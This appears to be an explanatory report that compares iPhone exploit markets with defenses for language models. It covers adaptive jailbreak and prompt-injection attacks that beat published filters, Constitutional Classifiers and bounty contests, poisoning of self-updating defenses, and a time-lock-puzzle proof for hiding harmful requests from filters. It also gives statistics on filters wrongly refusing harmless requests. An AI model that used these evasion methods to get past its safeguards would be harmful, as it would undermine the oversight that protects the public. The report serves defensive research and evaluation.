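Where Apple has no exact rule for identifying attacks, it has to block some harmless content to stop them. For example, it can't always distinguish a family photograph from an attack sent as a message attachment. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people whom spies might target, blocks most message attachments, some web features and FaceTime calls from strangers. This makes attacks harder, but nearly everything it blocks is harmless, so Apple recommends the setting to very few people.

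### What buyers offered

Apple pays outsiders who report serious flaws. Its first bounty program, in 2016, paid at most $200,000. The company raised the ceiling to $1 million in 2019 and to $2 million in November 2025, and bonuses can now bring the total above $5 million. Apple raised its other ceilings at the same time:

| Type of attack | Earlier maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, with no action by the user | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
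| Remote, after one click | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Wireless, from nearby | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| On a locked phone in the attacker's hands | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| From inside an app's sandbox | $150,000 | $500,000 |

Brokers, who buy exploits and resell them mainly to governments, have offered more. Zerodium advertised $1 million for a remote iPhone jailbreak in 2015, $1.5 million in 2016 and $2 million in 2019. In 2024 another broker, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million.

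These are advertised prices, and few people collect them. Since 2020 Apple has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers, an average of roughly $44,000 each. Most actual sale prices are secret, but Senator Dianne Feinstein later said the FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 for a way into a single locked iPhone. Offers can also rise because more governments want spyware, even if iPhones are no harder to break into, and they can fall when exploits are plentiful. In May 2020 Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because it had received too many.

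Still, Apple's maximum bounty rose tenfold in nine years, and brokers' offers also rose. The price of a solved CAPTCHA stayed near a tenth of a cent for most of that time. Doubts about individual offers can't account for a difference that large.

### Flaws that no update can reach

Apple can't update every part of an iPhone. The first instructions the phone runs when it starts, which the rest of the startup process relies on, are permanently written into the chip so that no attacker can alter them. Apple can't alter them either, so any mistake in them remains for the life of the phone.

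In September 2019 a researcher published checkm8, which exploited a flaw Apple could not patch in every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Free jailbreaks built on it soon followed. In June 2026 researchers at the company Paradigm Shift published another such exploit, usbliter8, for the A12 and A13 chips, which Apple introduced in 2018 and 2019. According to TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026), phones with the affected chips still ran the latest iOS. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Your aging iPhone might be vulnerable to a flaw Apple can't patch* that the only remedy is a phone with a newer processor.

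Both flaws require physical access to the phone, so a criminal can't use them against strangers over the internet. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Apple users told to watch out for 'unpatchable' iPhone security issues*, adds that usbliter8 is very difficult to exploit. Chawake (2026), in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces 'unpatchable' iPhone hack offline*, reports that a lawsuit accused a researcher of stealing valuable trade secrets and that a judge ordered the exploit taken offline. Apple can win this part of the contest only in the sense that the number of vulnerable phones falls as owners replace them.

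### Expensive exploits become cheap ones

The description of iPhone attacks in Apple's 2025 announcement was soon out of date. Apple had stated that no widespread malware attack on the iPhone had ever succeeded, and that the only attacks it saw on the system itself came from spyware that cost millions of dollars and targeted very few people.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows one set of iPhone exploits through three owners. A customer of a spyware company was using parts of it in February 2025. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites, where it attacked visiting iPhones in any country to steal cryptocurrency. Underhill (2026), in *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones*, reports thousands of victims.

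Apple's defenses forced the kit's makers to do a lot of work. Its 23 exploits made up five complete chains. Five exploits got in through the browser, five defeated pointer authentication, two escaped the sandbox, six attacked the kernel and five got past another barrier protecting the system's memory. Pointer authentication had not ended the attacks it was meant to stop, but attackers needed new ways around it as iOS changed.

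How the kit changed hands is uncertain. Google Threat Intelligence Group infers an active market in "second hand" exploits. In *Coruna Exploit* (2026), the security company iVerify attributes the kit to the United States and says that someone leaked or stole it before its resale.

Resale can make exploits first used by spies affordable to thieves. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a new exploit chain costs $2 million and works on 20 people before Apple fixes it. Each target must be worth more than $100,000 to the buyer, which rules out ordinary theft. A thief who later buys the same chain for $50,000 and uses it on 5,000 outdated phones needs just over $10 from each.

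Coruna worked only on versions of iOS up to 17.2.1, from December 2023, so the criminals were attacking phones whose owners had skipped about two years of updates. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several spyware vendors and suspected state groups had used a more current chain, DarkSword, since at least November 2025, and that it relied on flaws Apple did not yet know about. Apple had fixed the flaws by February 11, 2026, according to the news site AppleInsider. Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) says that a version leaked onto the internet a week after researchers identified the chain, and others began using it more broadly. Owners who had installed the updates were safe from it.

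### AI begins to find the flaws

The evidence from later in 2026 is more worrying for Apple because it concerns how much work it takes to make new exploits. In May, the security company Calif gave Apple the first public exploit of its kind to work despite Memory Integrity Enforcement. It ran on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. Calif had used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to help find the flaws and build the exploit. TechRadar's *'This work is a glimpse of what is coming'* contrasts the five days this took with the five years Apple spent on the defense.

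That comparison is a little unfair to Apple. Calif's attack began from an ordinary user account on the machine, according to the company's account in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*, and a spy attacking remotely would first have to gain that access. Apple also fixed the flaws within about two months. But attackers had been expected to need far longer even for an attack that starts from such an account, and Calif continued its work. In *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, the company counted 38 flaws reported to Apple since March.

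On October 16, at a conference in Paris, Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro, the first since iOS 9 to survive a restart on current hardware. AI models again helped with the analysis and debugging. Calif's *iPhone* (2026) also lists a demonstration of a one-click attack through the messaging app Signal.

Early in November, Calif jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on. The attack arrived as a PDF sent over Apple's short-range AirDrop service, and the phone stayed jailbroken after an update to iOS 27.2 (Rechsteiner, *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, 2026). The user had to accept the file (中华网, *开启锁定模式的iPhone 18 Pro被越狱，升级iOS 27.2仍保留状态*, 2026). As recently as March, Apple knew of no spyware that defeated Lockdown Mode.

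### Has the high price lasted?

The defenders' advantage on the iPhone lasted about a decade, from the mid-2010s to 2025, longer than any CAPTCHA design held out. Whether it will survive AI is unclear. Calif has not published the total cost of its iPhone work, and its staff are unusually skilled, so the five days spent on the Mac exploit can't be used to estimate the price of a remote attack on a phone. The company has released no public tool for the iPhone jailbreak, and WinFuture found no sign in October that anyone was using the flaws in real attacks. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that Apple responded with an update.

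Apple can use the same kind of model to find and fix flaws in its own code before release. This favors the defender if flaws are limited in number and Apple finds them first. For now, attackers with AI help seem to be finding them faster than Apple expected. A fall in brokers' offers over the next year or two would be the clearest sign that the price of attacks had fallen sharply. A well-maintained iPhone is still far too expensive a target for most criminals, but an outdated one no longer is.

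### Which of Apple's advantages an AI developer has

AI developers lack Apple's most important advantage, the ability to block a whole class of attacks the way Apple can block a whole class of memory errors. They can't do this for jailbreaks because no exact rule separates dangerous answers from harmless ones. They can write exact rules for the software around a model, such as which files an agent may open, but not for everything the model may write.

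A company that runs its model on its own servers has more control over updates than Apple does, because users can't decline a fix. The criminals who used Coruna depended on people who hadn't updated their phones for two years, but users of a hosted model can't stay on an old version unless the company keeps it available. Someone looking for iPhone flaws can also practice unseen on their own phone, whereas the company hosting a model can see attempts to attack it. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't fix a weakness in their copies, just as Apple can't fix a flaw in the startup code of iPhones it has already sold, though those phones eventually wear out and the copies of the model don't.

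Apple also benefited from having few serious opponents. Building a chain of iPhone exploits took rare skills, and those who could pay for one usually saved it for a few valuable targets, because each use risked exposing it. By contrast, anyone can try to jailbreak a chatbot, and many people do it for fun and post the results. AI developers can make universal jailbreaks hard to find, but they have less reason than Apple to expect that whoever finds one will keep it secret.

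## Twelve published defenses for language models, retested

Designers of defenses for language models have usually tested them only against a fixed list of known attacks and published the score, whereas Apple spent years attacking its own memory defense. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve of these defenses with attacks tuned to each one. The designers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

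### Four kinds of defense

Some of the twelve target jailbreaks, and the rest target prompt injection. They work in four ways.

Prompting defenses change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks outside material so the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. RPO adds a string of text automatically optimized to make the model refuse harmful requests.

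Training defenses change the model itself. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it to ignore instructions in the part of its input that should hold only data. Circuit Breakers trains it to disrupt its own internal computation when it starts to write something harmful.

Four of the twelve defenses are filters: PIGuard, PromptGuard, a detector from the company Protect AI, and Google's Model Armor. Each is a separate classifier that blocks whatever looks like an attack.

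The last two defenses depend on a check that the attacker presumably doesn't know about. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from something it read and not from the user.

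### From near zero to above 90%

The reported success rate of attacks against MetaSecAlign was 2% on AgentDojo, a standard test in which an agent does office work while reading text that contains planted instructions. The tuned attack raised that rate to 96%. Circuit Breakers failed on every request in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and Data Sentinel failed in every case the group tried.

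The most detailed results come from 80 AgentDojo cases, in which an automated attack had up to 800 tries at each. These are the figures for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defense | Success of fixed attack | Success of tuned attack | Median tries needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
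| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard held up best, but the agent using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended one. PIGuard raised the median number of tries an attacker needed from 13 to 46, which is a small obstacle for an automated attack. The medians exclude cases where the attack never succeeded, so they somewhat understate PIGuard's effect.

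The choice of model mattered too. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the tuned attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defense and 47% to 81% of the time with a defense. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have raised those figures.

The group also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and participants beat all 40 challenges, which covered a range of models and defenses. In the 29 scenarios tested with both people and the automated attack, at least one person succeeded in each one, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the people, since many of them worked on each scenario and the automated attack had a single run. Among individuals who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

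### How a fixed test misleads

A fixed attack may be so weak that it fails even without a defense. The one in AgentDojo never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, so any defense added to that model would have a perfect attack success rate of 0%. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defense, found the same problem with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, where the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without a defense.

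Some old attacks also stop working while others still succeed. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran 19 published attacks on six models. Attacks that asked the model to play a fictional character worked on at least 95% of harmful requests to Vicuna, an early open-weight model, but on no more than 1% of those to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The best attack that disguised the request as another kind of task, with more tries allowed, still worked on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. A test set containing only the fictional-character attacks would have missed this weakness.

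Recently released models show a similar gap. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts, while adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

A fixed test can even rank defenses in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods on an open-weight OpenAI model. The method that did better on fixed attacks let through 57.4% of adaptive attacks, compared with 37.0% for the other method.

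*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks than the first retest did. It tested several defenses, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, on a small open-weight model. The average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Weaker adaptive attacks could also explain the smaller gap, so this result doesn't show that the defenses are better than Nasr and colleagues found.

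### What a sound test requires

The testers should know how the defense works, have a large budget, and include skilled people as well as programs. They also need to run the same attacks on the undefended model and count the harmless requests the defense blocks.

Luo and Han point out that some researchers calculate "attack success rate" as an average over all attempts, while others count a request as broken if any attempt works. If an attack works on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The same defense could therefore have a published rate of 5% or 92%, and only the second figure describes what an attacker who keeps trying can do.

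Scoring can also go wrong. Most researchers use a language model to judge whether an answer was harmful, and attacks can fool the judge. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a scoring error that a stronger attack would not expose. A defense's benefit was statistically significant in three of four tests or in none, depending only on which text the defense could read during scoring.

### Would the attacks work on a real service?

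The attackers in the twelve-defense study had advantages that a criminal might lack. The automated attack received each filter's suspicion score for its last attempt, which a commercial service would normally hide. It could also fail hundreds of times without losing an account. But secrecy alone gave limited protection. On one open-weight model, the attack beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked and 95% of the time with it.

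The free retries matter more. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of the contestants' submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. At 0.4%, an attacker needs 250 tries on average, which is easy in a contest. If the service banned each account after ten failures, the chance of success per account would be about 4%. These figures are rough because contestants differed in skill. With PromptGuard in place, the share of successful submissions rose on five of six models. Still, a defense that fails against unlimited attempts may be useful to a company that limits them.

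Most of the twelve were also single research prototypes, while a large AI company runs several safeguards at once. Luo and Han tested combinations of 15 defenses and found that well-chosen combinations blocked many more attacks with little loss of usefulness. But they used existing attacks, none of them designed to beat those combinations. Nasr and colleagues report that their tuned attacks got past several filters used together. Neither experiment reproduces the defenses of a company that trains its own filters, watches its traffic and bans accounts, as Anthropic does with its Constitutional Classifiers.

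Nasr and colleagues did not test defenses such as CaMeL, which restrict what an agent can do instead of trying to recognize attacks, because their attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet given these defenses the same kind of systematic, independent testing.

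### Does the field reward breaking things?

The published record may make defenders look worse than they are. Zhang counted more papers on attacks than on defenses and blames incentives for the surplus. It was larger in security conferences and journals, with 189 papers on attacks and 90 on defenses, than in AI ones, with 332 and 297. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, also find fewer and less varied defenses than attacks. But companies have reason to keep their best protections secret, so a defense can work well for years without appearing in the literature.

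Zhang considers the reply that a young field should study attacks first, because nobody can defend against threats they don't understand. That is reasonable for new kinds of system, but researchers have been cataloguing some of these attacks for a decade. Zhang also acknowledges that the counts cover only papers that reviewers chose to cite.

Reviewers can also be too lenient with defenses. *yet another broken defense* (Carlini, 2024) describes how a leading conference accepted a paper that made impossible claims about an image defense. Carlini, who later worked on the twelve-defense study, broke the defense three times as its designers tried to repair it, changing one line of code each time.

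Incentives probably distort the overall picture, because a researcher who attacks a defense and fails has little to publish. But they don't invalidate individual results, such as MetaSecAlign letting through 96% of the tuned attacks. The bias is a reason to doubt that all defenses are this weak and to want more published accounts of failed attacks.

### Defenses that keep learning

All twelve defenses stayed the same while the attacker adapted. A company can instead update its defense whenever someone gets through. *Rapid Response* (2024) found that the best methods for doing this needed only one example of each attack strategy to cut the attacks' success more than fifteenfold.

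Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a filter maintained by the Chinese security company Sangfor, where some of them work. Since April 2026, each update has begun with staff confirming a new threat and supplying at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 more, half of them harmful requests and half harmless ones with a similar form or the same topic. The system keeps the examples that the current filter classifies wrongly or with low confidence, adds some easier ones, and trains a new version. It releases that version only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any old one.

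In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, taking 16 to 24 hours for each, compared with the 40 to 90 hours Sangfor's staff had needed. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples. Retraining also cut the share of harmless role-play requests that the filter wrongly blocked in one test from 66.9% to 1.7%, while the filter still caught nearly 98% of the harmful ones.

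But the 16 hours begin only when Sangfor's staff learn of the threat, so an attacker who keeps a jailbreak quiet may have much longer. Ming and colleagues also tested the filter mainly on threats it had already learned, not against someone trying to beat the latest version.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tests its own system against adaptive attacks. After each task, a language model checks whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the system writes a general rule about what to watch for, and it shows the agent the most relevant rules before later tasks. On the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the defense cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 98% to 17.8% and of another from 50% to 7.8%. Llama Guard 3, a widely used fixed filter, cut them only to 97.9% and 39.9%. The gain was smaller on Kimi K3, which already resisted attacks better. There,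 the first attack's success rate fell from 19.4% to 10.4%.

Much of the benefit came from rules the system learned early. In a separate experiment, the attack succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defense, 13.4% when the system stopped learning after 100 harmful requests, and 9.4% when it kept learning. Le and colleagues concede that the system may do worse against attacks very different from those it has seen. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports near-zero attack success after a first batch of 20 examples, but its tests used four known attack methods, so the result is weak evidence about new ones.

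### Who has tested the learners?

Independent adaptive tests of these systems are still scarce. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attacked two earlier defenses that had trained against an evolving opponent and succeeded over 92% of the time, but it used the released versions, which could not learn from the new attacks. The paper's own filter, trained in repeated rounds against its attack program, catches an average of 95% of unsafe requests on nine standard test sets and passes nearly all harmless ones. That score comes from the filter's own designers, as in the twelve original papers.

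*CAITLYN* (2026) describes a self-updating defense against prompt injection and includes a test closer to the real contest between attackers and defenders. Attackers who could read the defense's rules got 38 of 113 previously blocked attacks through. The system then updated itself and closed most of the openings with little harm to ordinary use. A defender would most need to know how often the attackers could have reopened them, and how much effort that would have taken.

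Attackers can also target a defense's learning process. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied the Rapid Response method, which they say Anthropic uses in some of its safeguards. By corrupting 1% of the training examples, they could make a filter block up to 100% of certain harmless requests or miss up to 96% of certain jailbreaks. *Membrane* (2026) reports milder damage when its designers tried to mislead their own system through its normal learning process. Attack success rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether a successful attack can teach Le and colleagues' system rules that are too broad.

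An attacker who can't get a dangerous answer might therefore still make the service refuse its customers, which would pressure the company to loosen its filters. Sangfor has a person confirm each new threat, partly to prevent this. The check takes about two hours per update and works only as long as the staff can tell a real attack from a planted one.

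## Constitutional Classifiers: filters around the model

Unlike most of the twelve retested defenses, Constitutional Classifiers protect commercial models. Anthropic built these filters for its own products and paid outsiders to attack them. The company designed them first to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since early 2025, they have come to need far less computing power and have probably become harder to beat, although skilled testers have gotten past more than one version. Theorists have also proved that filters can't be guaranteed to catch everything, but the proofs don't show how hard it is to beat one.

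### From a written list to a trained filter

The "constitution" is a plain-English list of the kinds of content to allow and block. For chemical weapons, for example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not content on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic considers the allowed categories essential because the filters block too much without them. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the list and rebuild the training data from it.

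Language models write most of that data:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Further programs translate and reword the examples, or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and writes new attacks.
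5. Staff add harmless material collected from contractors.

Anthropic used this data to train two language models as filters, an input filter for requests and an output filter for answers. Among other things, the input filter is trained to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output filter checks only the answer and might miss a coded one.

The output filter has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen, so it makes a new estimate after every token. Let pₜ be its estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. For a harmful training answer of T tokens, the main part of the training penalty is

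−log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log p_T

For a harmless answer, 1 − pₜ replaces pₜ. Lowering the penalty therefore teaches the filter to recognize a dangerous answer as early as it can. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as pₜ passes a chosen threshold. It can't undo this, so Anthropic gradually replaces pₜ with the highest estimate so far as training goes on. One early false alarm then raises the penalty for the rest of a harmless answer, just as a real user would lose the rest of the answer.

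### What the first version stopped

Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The filters cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%, and increased the computation needed to answer by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from chance, though the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

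Anthropic also compared the layers on a random sample of prompts that people had written to attack an early version. A model without any safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training reduced that only to 14%, but adding the input filter reduced it to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%. The starting figure was probably so low because attackers had often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the filters.

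These tests used fixed sets of prompts, so they had the weaknesses that Nasr and colleagues describe. Some of the 10,000 prompts used techniques absent from the training data, and some targeted filters in general, but nobody was adjusting them in response to what this system blocked, and Anthropic needed people to do that.

### Two contests with prizes

The first contest was private and lasted two months. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and Anthropic's central estimate is 4,720. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got at least half the detail of an unguarded model on all ten questions. When Anthropic required the full detail, the best participant succeeded on six questions across all their reports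 combined.

Many of the most successful reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the filters. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had triggered. Anthropic didn't count it, although an attacker on a real service could have used the same error.

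More seriously, this early version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. No company could sell such a service, so the result was only weak evidence about filters customers would tolerate.

The second contest, in February 2025, was open to the public and used questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants passed them all in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged borderline universal. The four shared $55,000.

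The participants had two advantages over a criminal. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas it could patch them on a real service.

The contest showed that this version did not eliminate jailbreaks. It gives only a rough idea of how much effort a jailbreak takes, because hundreds of people duplicated one another's work and the winner needed less than a week. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* says that a new invitation-only contest began that May, using the filters that guarded Claude Opus 4. The company also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that people had found on public forums.

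### Reading the model's internal activity

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in filtering requests and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent when read without the request. Such tricks made the model less capable. On graduate-level science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Anthropic found this difference worrying because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's ability less. OpenAI's best jailbreak of GPT-5.6 found by automated search barely reduced that model's ability.

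The successor, which Anthropic described in January 2026, makes three changes. A single filter now reads the answer together with the request, which makes disguises easier to recognize but takes 50% more computation. To reduce that, a lighter first stage screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to this filter. The first stage can be oversensitive because the exchanges it flags are checked again instead of refused.

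The third change replaces the first stage with a probe, which uses numbers that the model has already computed while writing. If ψₜ is the list of those numbers at token t, the probe's score is

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For an open-weight model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, that takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. During training, Anthropic averages the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't get a whole answer flagged.

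In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the filter's. This combination works better than two ordinary filters because the errors of the probe and the filter overlap less. Defense in depth depends on layers that make different errors, which is hard to achieve with two filters that read the same text.

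People attacked each version in turn, trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Relative cost | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
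| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the fall in added computation. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation when it protects Claude Opus 4.

The same announcement reports an 87% drop in refusals, which is less convincing because it compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The older design in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the drop from that rate is about a third. Both intermediate versions also refused less traffic than the final one.

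The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. If the final system had been no better than the oldest one, testers would have found 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The differences among the three newer versions are too small to rank them.

No participant found a universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,700 hours. Participants found none in the two-stage version either, but Anthropic acknowledges that experts outside the contest found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. The participants' failure therefore doesn't show that the most skilled attackers can't find a universal jailbreak. Outside testers have since measured those attackers' costs.

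### The filters on current models

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were guarding their leading models with layers of this kind, and that Google DeepMind had promised to do the same. Using an open-source test system, the paper also shows that attackers can beat layered filters one after another, so extra layers may add less protection than one would expect from their separate scores.

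OpenAI's first filter checks for a topic, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's checks for jailbreak attempts. Detecting a topic is simpler, but it also sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

When a filter fires in Anthropic's Fable 5, the user gets an answer from Opus 5, a less capable model, so a false positive means a worse answer rather than no answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that at launch the company deliberately sent almost all biology questions to Opus 5, because its tests had shown that Fable 5 could give someone making a biological weapon help unavailable elsewhere. A precise filter would have taken weeks or months longer to build, and a crude one let people use Fable 5 for everything else in the meantime.

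In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, then retrained the filter on new data. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. People can now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Anthropic checked that the filter still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement includes no jailbreak results, so the effect on robustness is unknown.

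Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which makes it unusable for professional drug development. A better filter may not solve this, since the same work can be used to help or harm people. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic plans to give researchers access through programs that check who they are.

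### Other filters, tested with the models they protect

Researchers often test a jailbreak on a model alone, even though a commercial service would have filters around it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten attack methods on seven models, with six filters checking the requests and, where possible, the answers. At least one filter could detect nearly every method. For example, an attack that disguised requests as programming tasks worked on 71% of requests to GPT-4o alone. With filters added, 41% of its attempts got past OpenAI's moderation filter, 13% past Llama Guard, and 2% past OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

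The researchers also ran the filters on 417 plainly harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on the same topics, without any jailbreak:

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Seconds per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation filter | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
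| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

PromptGuard and o3 let the fewest attacks through, usually under 5%. But PromptGuard also blocked every harmless prompt in the set, so its success against attacks means little. The harmless prompts were hard cases, such as a request for a history of bomb technology, and ordinary users would see fewer errors. Each o3 check takes seven seconds and costs about a cent, which could easily be more than the answer costs.

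Xin and colleagues describe the filters as currently winning. That conclusion holds for the attacks they tested, most of which were designed to fool a model rather than a filter. It corrects the impression left by papers that report high success rates against unprotected models, but it doesn't extend to attackers who adapt to the filters. The models tested were also old by 2026.

### What a fast filter can't see

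Filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because a filter of the same size would roughly double the cost of each answer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can exploit this gap, at least in principle. The proof covers filters that read only the prompt and run much faster than the model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, it constructs a source of harmful prompts, and a model that obeys them, such that no filter of this kind can tell the two sources apart.

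The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The maker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and chooses a starting number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

To find it, a solver squares r, keeps the remainder after division by n, squares that remainder, and so on for t squarings. Cryptographers believe that nobody can do this much faster without knowing p and q, even with many computers working at once. The maker knows p and q, and so can replace the enormous exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

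Take p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 4 × 10 = 40, keeps the remainder of 24, and finds that 2²⁴ also leaves 16 when divided by 55. The shortcut saves little with numbers this small. But if t is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the maker needs a few thousand multiplications at most for primes of the usual size.

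In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request into random-looking digits, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The attacker then takes a program that writes innocent prompts by choosing words at random, and uses the encrypted digits to make those choices, so the prompt reads exactly like an innocent one. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle to decrypt the request, and obeys it. A fast filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

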